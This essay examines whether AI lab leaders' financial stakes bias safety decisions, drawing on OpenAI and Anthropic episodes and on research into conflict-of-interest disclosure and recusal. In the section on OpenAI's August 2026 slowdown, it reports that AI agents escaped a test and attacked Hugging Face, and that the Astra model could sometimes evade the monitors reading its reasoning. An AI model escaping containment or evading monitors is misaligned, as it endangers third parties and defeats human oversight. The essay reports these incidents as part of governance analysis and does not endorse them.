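A leader's sincerity is weak evidence of whether she was biased, so a director has to look at what the lab did. A single decision is seldom strong evidence either. Suppose half of all chief executives with large stakes are biased, and biased ones approve 60% of close calls while unbiased ones approve 50%. If a chief executive approves one close call, the chance that she is biased rises from 50% to about 55%. If she approves ten in a row, it rises to 86%. Labs release so few major models that ten close calls could take several years to collect.

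### Patterns that would count as evidence

The most direct sign of bias is a run of mistakes that all favor release. Unbiased people make mistakes too, but some should favor release and others caution. The split need not be even, because a lab that takes catastrophes seriously should err more often toward caution. Mistakes that favor release are also easier to detect. An accident may reveal that a released model was unsafe, but usually nobody finds out that a withheld model was safe. A reviewer who counts only known mistakes will therefore overestimate the share that favor release, even at an unbiased lab.

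Another sign of bias is that a lab relaxes a rule just as the rule becomes expensive to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that some labs had weakened their safety commitments over time without clear justification. They added that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise unless the lab publishes a log of changes with reasons. The timing is some evidence of bias, but people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it. A reviewer should also ask who proposed the change, what test results that person had seen, and whether the lab tightened anything at the same time.

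Decisions that follow fundraising also look suspicious, but the timing can easily be a coincidence. Suppose a lab has four evenly spaced funding rounds or share sales a year, and a reviewer flags any decision made within 30 days before or after one. Those periods cover about 240 days, so roughly two-thirds of all decisions would be flagged by chance. If the reviewer looked at six decisions, all six would be flagged by chance about 9% of the time. The reviewer should at least choose the number of days before looking at the dates.

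### Records to request

| Decision | Records | Comparison | Possible sign of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Test plans, dated results and each version of the launch schedule | Testing time planned and testing time used, against the launch date | Testing gets shorter when it runs late, but the launch date stays put |
| Buying compute | Bids, prices and minutes showing who took part | Terms from a supplier that a leader partly owns, against terms from other suppliers | The lab pays more, or invites fewer bids, when a leader has a stake |
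| Funding safety work | Compute budgets, requests for more and the replies | Compute promised against compute delivered, and refusal rates for safety teams against other teams | Leaders refuse safety teams more often than product teams |
| Changing the safety rules | Dated drafts and the test results known at the time | Each change against the results it excused | Leaders loosen a rule soon after a result that would have triggered it |

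Some of these records should already exist at OpenAI. Before testing, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" under its Preparedness Framework. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The company's Safety Advisory Group can disagree with what the scores suggest, and the company records the group's reasoning. A director could list every such disagreement and count how many made release easier.

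The count might well include some cautious decisions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

Directors may have to make these comparisons themselves. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety frameworks they scored a zero for involving internal auditors, who would do this kind of checking at a bank.

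### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that.

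About six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work.

It is hard to say how much compute OpenAI should have provided by then. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. Suppose the team had used 3% of the secured compute after ten months. At 20% a year, it should have received nearly 17%, so OpenAI would have badly broken its promise. At 5% a year, it should have received about 4%. If the plan was 1% or 2% in the first year, the team would have been ahead of schedule.

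OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the promise had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still being kept. The original announcement did say that many teams would contribute, though it called Superalignment the company's main bet. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the company has until July 2027 to fulfill the promise.

The case for bias is that OpenAI's leaders won public credit for a promise and then used the chips for work that earned money sooner. The refusals reportedly continued for months, so a single budgeting mistake is an unlikely explanation. But chips were scarce, and Kahn's report does not give the refusal rate for other teams. Office politics may also have played a part. Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, and five of the sources said the team's problems grew worse afterward, although another said they existed from the start. Altman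 and Greg Brockman also favored testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones, so they may have thought the compute was more useful elsewhere.

There is fairly strong evidence that the team got much less than most people expected, but weak evidence that anyone's personal wealth was the reason. Altman ran the company and had almost no stake in it. Kahn's sources said two other executives, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, were involved in the refusals, so a proper test would need to include what each of them owned at the time.

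Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing the paperwork. A reviewer who interviews staff should first find out what they could lose by answering honestly.

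### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to meet the minimum requirements of laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new document has no such rule and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. OpenAI now writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

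The two frameworks differ less than the critics suggest. The older framework commits OpenAI to outside testing only if the company decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The new framework is also stricter in some respects. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a much lower threshold than the older framework's thousands of casualties. It adds harmful manipulation as a risk category and requires OpenAI to publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

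The main disagreement is whether the new document will gradually replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. If that is true, the company has added a legal document without loosening anything. Critics worry that only the new document carries penalties, which Stelling and colleagues put at up to $1 million per violation under California law. Any company's lawyers would want to promise less in a document that regulators can enforce, whoever owned the shares, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of personal bias. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI ignored the older framework once following it became expensive.

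### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI faced that situation within three months. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had also just dealt with the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from a test.

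After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work.

The leaders delayed valuable work, announced that their next product might be dangerous and used scarce compute to monitor it. Leaders who always put revenue first would not have chosen this, but a chief executive who cared only about the company's value could have ordered the same pause, because the lab had few attractive alternatives. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to the police, and customers might have left a lab that seemed unable to control its own models.

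OpenAI's earlier decisions were less cautious. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Both decisions favored continuing the tests and look wrong now, but they came to light because an attack followed. If OpenAI needlessly stopped another test that spring, people outside the company probably never heard about it.

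The restart is harder to judge. OpenAI resumed the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. It had said in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so. Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI could reply that it had set out the new safeguards in public posts before the restart, and that the framework does not say where it must specify them. Dated drafts would help show whether OpenAI's staff wrote the conditions for restarting before or after they saw the latest results. The restart is much less suspicious if they wrote them before.

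OpenAI also released Astra despite a known drawback. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The company pointed to other tests in which Astra behaved better than the earlier model. Publishing the result is evidence against deliberate concealment, but it does not show whether the people who approved the release had decided in advance how much monitoring ability they were willing to lose.

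Altman's decision to rule out a stock market listing in 2026 also seems to count against a rush for money, though only weakly. A listing would make it easier for colleagues such as Brockman to sell shares, but Altman has almost no stake to sell, waiting might raise the price, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner. The model delays requested by a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit are more relevant, although they reflect the committee's judgment rather than the executives'.

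### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its 2023 unilateral promise to pause. It said it did so because if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it admitted difficulty ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. This fits the pattern of relaxing a rule as it starts to constrain the company. A promise to pause has no such effect while every model is far from the limit, but by then a pause was becoming a real possibility. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made its argument about them then.

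Anthropic could answer that in 2023 it hoped governments or other labs would adopt similar limits, and that by 2026 it knew most had not. Changing a policy when the assumption behind it fails is reasonable, but so is asking why the company did not state that assumption as a condition at the start. Drafts and internal messages from before February would show whether the idea of dropping the promise came before or after the difficult test results.

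Critics raised the issue again just before Anthropic went public. A statement of 18 November, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

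Anthropic's prospectus gives the accusation some support. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, that it would otherwise lose to rivals, and that it will not slow down alone. But the founders' shares are only one possible reason for this approach. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about the reason.

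A reviewer can also ask whether a lab's leaders accept their own argument when a competitor makes it. OpenAI's framework has its own exception that applies when a rival makes a dangerous release. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several labs measure their risks against each other's, standards could fall across the industry. If that happened, each lab could truthfully blame the others for its own lower standards.

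### Competition, capital and sincere belief

Competition can explain most of these cases, since it would push a lab to relax its rules soon after a rival's release whatever the lab's leaders owned. OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison, because Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI while Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic is worth about $27 billion. Both companies have faced accusations of weakening promises that became inconvenient. This suggests that the pattern can occur without the chief executive having a large stake, although other people at OpenAI, including Brockman, do have large stakes.

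A safety decision may reflect a lab's need for capital rather than its leaders' personal finances. In May 2026, Altman testified that OpenAI could raise enough money only by becoming a for-profit company (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, recalled presenting a plan in 2017 to prevent a race between labs, and said Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The recollection may be unfair to Brockman, but even if it is accurate, the question was about money for OpenAI, and someone with no shares could have asked it.

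If capital is the real constraint, a lab should become more cautious when it has plenty of cash. This is hard to test because it is unclear how much cash counts as plenty. Anthropic took in more than it spent in the first half of 2026, as Mowshowitz notes, but its cash covers only about a sixth of its compute commitments.

The influence of a leader's personal finances is easiest to isolate when a lab buys compute from a supplier the leader partly owns. Competition and a shortage of capital should both push the lab toward the best supplier at the lowest price, so neither explains overpaying that supplier. The motives are harder to separate in a release decision, because growing the lab usually makes the leader richer, brings in more capital and strengthens the lab against rivals.

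Of the possible explanations for a lab leader's safety decisions, sincere belief is the hardest to distinguish from financial interest. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) argued against the theory that labs warn about extinction to raise their share prices or to win rules that shut out competitors. It showed that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligent AI in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate instead.

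Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. If people with no stake in a lab are this worried, lab leaders might give the same warnings even without a financial stake.

The dates are good evidence that Amodei's shares did not create his fears, since he had no shares at the time. They also make Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pause more believable, because he already thought nine years earlier that labs had to act together. But they are very weak evidence of whether shares affect his decisions now. A person can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still underestimate the danger of the model his company wants to launch next week. Acting on a specific worry may delay a product, unlike warning about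 AI in general.

Amodei's earlier views could serve as a baseline. Alexander describes him at OpenAI as constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release, and he now runs a lab that releases far more capable models. His financial stake has grown enormously since then, but safeguards have also improved, he has seen what happened after earlier releases, and he has become responsible for a company with thousands of employees. The comparison doesn't show which of these caused the change.

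Some people have given up money over their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though, as Alexander notes, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such resignations show that money does not control everybody. But if the most worried employees leave, the remaining employees who hold shares will be more optimistic than outsiders, even if their shares have never influenced them.

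### Better tests

No published study appears to have measured how leaders' financial holdings affect safety decisions at AI labs. The effect can't be estimated from the documented cases, because there are few of them and each has several plausible explanations. A lab could produce better evidence by changing how it reviews its models.

A lab could ask a second group of reviewers, who do not know the commercial stakes, to assess the same test results as the first group. The lab would withhold the launch date, the expected revenue and any news of a rival's plans. The second group would write down a risk estimate and a recommendation before speaking to the first. Reviewers may guess which model they are looking at, so the lab could mix in older and invented cases. They should also be able to ask for more tests, because otherwise the first group could bias them by choosing what they see.

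A difference in risk estimates between outsiders who don't know about a launch and employees who know about it and own shares would show the effect of commercial pressure in general. To estimate the effect of the shares, the lab would also need outside reviewers who know about the launch but own no shares. Suppose the uninformed outsiders put the accident risk at 0.8%, the informed outsiders at 0.75%, and the employees at 0.6%. Knowing about the launch would then account for 0.05 percentage points of the difference. The other 0.15 points could come from the shares, but also from the employees' better knowledge of the model or their loyalty to colleagues.

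Outside reviewers are becoming easier to find. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduces assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest. These assessors could serve as the group without shares if their disclosures confirm that they own none. They may still want to keep their access to the lab, which could make them reluctant to give unwelcome answers.

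Recording predictions before testing would take less work. Each adviser would write down the result they expect, the result that would make them delay the release, and the chance of specific problems within six months. The lab could not then set the passing score at 97% after learning that its filter had scored 97%.

The predictions would also create a record that anyone could check. Suppose an adviser gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated problems, such as somebody publishing a method that defeats a safeguard. If those estimates are right, about one of the problems should happen, and the chance of four or more is below 2%. If four or more do happen, the adviser was either very unlucky or too optimistic. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so the lab would have to assume, perhaps wrongly, that people who underestimate the risk of small failures also underestimate the risk of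 large ones.

The most direct way to test the effect of personal money would be to compare advisers who own shares with advisers who don't, but few labs have enough advisers. A study would need roughly 64 people in each group to reliably detect a moderate difference, about half the usual spread in people's estimates. Following the same advisers as their holdings change would rule out differences in character and expertise, as it did in the studies of doctors. A lab could also collect more data from a small group by asking each adviser to rate 20 or 30 past cases with the outcomes hidden.

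## Disclosure: what it achieves and how it can backfire

A board can act on a conflict of interest without waiting for good evidence of bias, which could take a lab years to collect. Boards often start with disclosure, partly because it takes little effort and lets the conflicted person keep their financial interest and still make the decision.

Disclosure can lead the audience to discount advice from someone with money at stake. It can also lead the person disclosing to behave better, or to turn the interest down so that they have nothing embarrassing to report. Most disclosure rules rely mainly on the audience's response, but experiments and field studies suggest that the effect on the discloser is more dependable.

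### A jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people discount biased advice when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed the value of the coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

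Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted accurate guesses. The rest earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type describing how the adviser earned money.

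| Average per round | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

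Disclosure made the advice worse, with conflicted advisers exaggerating by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and by about $7 when the estimator knew about it. Cain suggests that advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing, and that they may also raise their figures because they expect the estimator to discount them.

The estimators did discount the suggestion after disclosure, but not enough. The suggestion rose by $4, while the gap between it and their guess grew by only about $2.50. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

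The jars in the experiment held $18.16 on average and most students undervalued them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. With disclosure, individual guesses were further off, but their average was almost exactly right. Cain therefore also measured errors against the unconflicted advisers' estimates, and disclosure still made the errors larger.

A second experiment avoided the problem by using local houses, which had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394.

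Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A lab leader who gives a sincere but biased estimate isn't lying, so a director would have no lie to detect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think their profession puts clients first, and increase it where they think everyone looks after themselves. This suggests that the same disclosure might help somewhat in a safety review but do some harm in a sales meeting.

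### Pressure to agree

People may follow advice even when they distrust it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) asked people in Pittsburgh to choose between two die-roll lotteries, A and B. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. In the experiment, another participant advised each chooser, and some of these advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked B.

In one experiment, advisers received a prize if the chooser picked the worse of two lotteries. Disclosing this raised the share of choosers who picked the worse lottery from 42% to 76%. Choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because they knew that doing so would deprive a stranger of a prize. The effect persisted when the prizes were worth more than twice as much.

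In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) describes a similar result among ferry passengers. A man offered them a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. The ticket was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it.

The ferry passengers were strangers giving up a few dollars, and a director has a legal duty to refuse a bad deal. But unlike the passengers, she has to keep working with the chief executive afterward. If he opens a board meeting by explaining that he owns part of a proposed supplier, a vote against the deal can look like an accusation.

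The effect of disclosure depends on who discloses the conflict and whether people can decide in private. In the lottery experiments, 75% of choosers picked the worse option when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when their written instructions disclosed it without the adviser's knowledge. In another version, the share who followed the advice fell from 88% to 50% once choosers could revise their decision after the adviser had left. A board can copy both conditions by having the company secretary or an outside lawyer send directors a written disclosure several days before the meeting, and by letting the directors decide in private.

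Disclosure can also make an adviser sound more expert. Sah and colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations in which men learned that they had early prostate cancer. Among patients whose surgeons admitted to a bias toward surgery, 71% later had surgery, compared with 26% of the others. Surgeons may have admitted bias more often to patients who suited surgery, but a randomized experiment with about 450 men found a smaller difference in the same direction, 74% against 65%. A founder who discloses billions in company stock might likewise persuade some listeners that she must have checked the model carefully.

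### Advisers who turn the conflict down

In the coin and lottery experiments, the advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. The advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and each advised someone who saw only a small corner of the grid and had to guess the number. An adviser could choose to be paid $5 if the guess was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

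Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose to have a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% did. The average advice was 62 dots too high in the first group and 8 dots too high in the second. Most of those who declined the conflict gave an ethical reason, though some also thought their advice would have more influence if they had no conflict.

In a third experiment, one group of advisers could choose whether to disclose. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 39% with no disclosure, 24% with voluntary disclosure and 16% with compulsory disclosure. Everyone in the voluntary group who had turned the conflict down chose to say so. The person receiving the advice also learned if an adviser had declined to disclose, which made silence look suspicious. Outsiders seldom notice when a lab leader has failed to mention an investment, so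 voluntary disclosure would probably work less well at a lab.

These results apply best to outside holdings. If a chief executive already has to publish every investment in a potential supplier, he may decide not to invest in one. A founder's stake in the lab is much harder to avoid, because she has usually owned it since the company was worth very little. If disclosure is the only rule that applies to her stake, her position is closer to that of the advisers in the coin experiment.

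### Payments to doctors

In the US, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 made companies report their payments to doctors. Payments as small as about $10 appear on a public website. Some states had similar laws earlier, so researchers can compare doctors who faced publicity with doctors who did not.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, studied a 2009 Massachusetts disclosure law by comparing doctors near the state border with doctors just across it. Prescriptions fell in all three groups of drugs they examined. A release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing*, 2020), puts the fall at 46% to 54% for brand-name cholesterol drugs, 50% to 56% for antidepressants and 31% to 32% for antipsychotics.

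These figures look too large to be the effect of disclosure alone. In the better studies, a single payment raises prescribing by only about 4% or 5%, so years of payments would need to have a much larger effect for disclosure to cut prescribing by half. Prescriptions for generic drugs also fell, by 25% to 33%, although generic manufacturers do not usually pay doctors. The researchers suspect that doctors became more careful about prescribing in general. Something else in Massachusetts may also have changed around the same time.

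*Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* examined the same law using data on 5,730 doctors in five states, and also found less prescribing of brand-name drugs. The change began before the state released any payment data that patients or hospital managers could react to, so some doctors probably changed their habits to avoid looking biased.

Nationally, publication seems to have had little effect on payments. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed $100 million in payments to 50,000 doctors from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs. Putting the data online did not significantly change the average monthly payment, though payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed the most. However, doctors and companies had known for some time that the data would be published,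 so the study could have missed an earlier response.

*Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) helps explain the mixed results. The researchers compared states with different disclosure rules, using nationwide payment records that drug companies had released, mostly under legal settlements. In states that made payments public, doctors who accepted less than $100 received less than their counterparts elsewhere, and doctors who accepted more than $100 received more. One explanation is that publicity makes doctors less willing to take money, so companies stop making small payments and pay more to the doctors they most want. The researchers could not fully rule out other differences between states as the cause.

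Four jurisdictions required companies to report payments to the authorities but kept the reports confidential. Payments there looked no different from those in states with no rule. This suggests that an AI lab's confidential file of its leaders' investments would deter very little unless someone with power over the decision reads it. It also suggests that publicity would discourage small holdings more than large ones. An executive might give up a $3 million stake in a chip maker to avoid bad press but keep one worth over $1 billion.

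### When the audience cannot use the information

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the most careful trials of disclosure to patients. The Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital, mailed some patients a letter disclosing that their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. Other patients received an ordinary appointment letter. Because the disclosure came from the hospital and arrived before the appointment, it avoided most of the social pressure in the lottery experiments.

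According to Sah, who worked on the trial, 57% of the patients who were sent the letter knew about their doctor's financial tie afterward. Patients who were sent the letter did not differ significantly in their trust in the doctor from those who weren't, and they kept their appointments just as often. Of those who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Sick people can't easily switch doctors, which gives them a reason to keep trusting the one they have.

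Even experts do not reliably make good use of disclosures. *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) reports that experts who reviewed papers for a journal gave much the same assessments whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) found that doctors who read summaries of invented drug trials were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded its trial as when the US government had. But they marked down rigorous industry-funded trials as well as weak ones, so they may have discounted good evidence.

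When a lab's leader calls a new model safe, the public has less to go on than the estimators in the coin experiment, who at least saw the jar for ten seconds. Suppose the lab puts the risk of a serious accident at 0.6%, and everyone knows that its chief executive owns $27 billion of its shares. The shares are a reason to suspect that the true risk is higher, but the public can't tell from them whether it is 0.7% or 6%.

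Most people also have no decision that disclosure could change. Customers can switch to another lab, but its leaders probably own shares in it too. People who never use the model but might be harmed by an accident don't have that option. This is the main failure of disclosure at AI labs, and more detail about the shares would not fix it.

### What the law makes AI companies publish

Listed companies in the United States must publish their ownership tables and any related-party transactions, which are deals between the company and one of its leaders, a leader's close relative, or a business in which either has an interest. The rule usually applies to deals above $120,000 in which the leader or relative has a material interest. Directors and executive officers must generally report their own trades in the company's shares within two business days.

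All of this became a continuing duty for Anthropic when it listed in November 2026. Outsiders can now follow Dario and Daniela Amodei's trades. It is less clear whether they can follow those of the other five co-founders, who are not executive officers. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies can generally operate without a majority of independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts and often reviews related-party deals.

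Securities law is designed to protect investors, so it misses some conflicts of interest that matter for safety. The ownership rules cover a leader's shares in the lab but not her investments elsewhere. If the lab buys power from a company she partly owns, the deal may appear only in an annual filing, months after the lab has signed. Releasing a model is not a transaction, so the lab never has to publish what its leaders stood to gain from it. The frontier AI laws in California and the European Union cover the risks of the models but not the finances of lab leaders.

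OpenAI has no listed shares, so it does not have to publish an ownership table, its executives' pay or most related-party deals. Its investors can demand this information by contract and keep it to themselves. If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus will generally have to describe related-party deals from roughly the previous three years, which could include some the public does not know about.

### OpenAI's audit committee and the House inquiry

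For now, the main check on conflicts at OpenAI is its board's audit committee, which covers directors and officers, including Altman, according to press reports quoted by the House Oversight Committee. In principle, disclosing conflicts to this committee is better than disclosing them to the public, because the committee can question an executive and block a deal. But without published details, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviews deals before or after the company agrees to them, or whether its members have their own holdings.

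In a letter dated 8 May 2026, the House committee's chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or a similar official and for every document concerning the audit committee, and set a deadline of 22 May. The House committee is investigating whether companies use charitable money to raise the value of businesses in which their executives have invested. Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion was one of the reasons for the inquiry.

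The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so it did not compel OpenAI to answer. It also did not ask directly for a list of Altman's investments. A full reply would show how OpenAI's process is meant to work, and perhaps how it handled particular deals, but Congress might still not learn everything he owns.

### A register that directors can use

A lab could do better than the law requires by keeping a register of its leaders' financial interests, organized by decision. The entry below is for the invented chief executive who owned 30% of an energy company and stood to gain $300 million from a power contract.

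| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person and interest | Chief executive: 30% of an energy company, through a family fund |
| Value | $1–10 billion, at the last funding round |
| Share of the person's wealth | More than half |
| Decision affected | Power contract for new data centers |
| Likely gain from the decision | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Who knew beforehand | All directors and the head of purchasing, 12 days before the vote |
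| What they could do | Reject the contract, or require competing bids |
| Last update | Four days before the vote |

Broad value bands are accurate enough for most purposes. Altman's stake in Helion, for example, falls in the same band under both reported valuations of the company. Bands also give leaders less reason to argue about the price of shares that do not trade. It is also useful to disclose what share of a leader's wealth a holding represents, since $50 million could be most of one executive's fortune and a tiny part of another's.

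The field lists who knew about the stake beforehand because late disclosure is nearly useless. A director who learns about it after the lab has signed can only complain. The field should therefore include names and a date, and someone other than the chief executive should fill it in.

Leaders should report any change in their financial interests within a few days and confirm that their whole disclosure is accurate before each major decision, since an annual form would miss too much. New executives should see the rules before they join, while they can still sell an investment or decide not to make it.

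The lab should publish the entries of the few people who decide on releases and large contracts, since confidential reporting did not seem to deter anyone in the study of payments to doctors. Naming every engineer who owns shares raises a reasonable privacy objection, so for them a total would be enough, such as "seven of the nine safety reviewers hold more than $10 million in company stock". Directors would then know they need another opinion, without knowing how much each engineer owns.

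If nobody can fill in the field for what the people informed of a conflict could do about it, the lab has disclosed the conflict without managing it. That field would be hard to fill in for a release decision at a lab where the chief executive has the final say and the only people who know the size of her stake report to her.

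## Recusal: keeping a conflicted person out of a decision

A chief executive who owns part of a supplier can keep the investment and let someone else decide whether to buy from that supplier. Recusal is a bigger sacrifice than disclosure because the executive gives up the decision. How much it helps depends on how much people with conflicts influence the decisions they take part in. The closest evidence comes from votes on the expert committees that advise the FDA.

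### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Before a difficult decision on a drug, the FDA may ask a committee of outside specialists to discuss the evidence and vote. The vote is advisory, but the agency followed it in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When they disagreed, the FDA was more likely than the committee to favor approval.

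*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a conflict of interest, yet the agency recused committee members only about 1% of the time. For 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, the researchers recalculated the result without the conflicted voters. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favorable at eight, but the outcome stayed the same at all 76.

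FDA advisory committee members with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to support the drug under review. The link was clearest among members with ties to a competitor, who might be expected to want the drug to fail. The FDA argued that these members were voting against their own financial interest, so money was not biasing the votes. It then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which extended the data to early 2008 and found no evidence that a conflict increases votes in favor of the member's financial interest.

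But Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings at which a voter had ties to the drug's own maker, too few to detect a moderate bias. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 people over 15 years. It separated people tied only to the maker from people tied to both the maker and its competitors. The last column of the table converts the paper's results into percentages, assuming that a voter with no ties has a 60% chance of supporting the drug.

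| Voter's financial ties | Odds of supporting the drug, compared with no ties | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Maker only | 1.49 times | 69% |
| Maker and competitors | 1.16 times (could be chance) | 64% |
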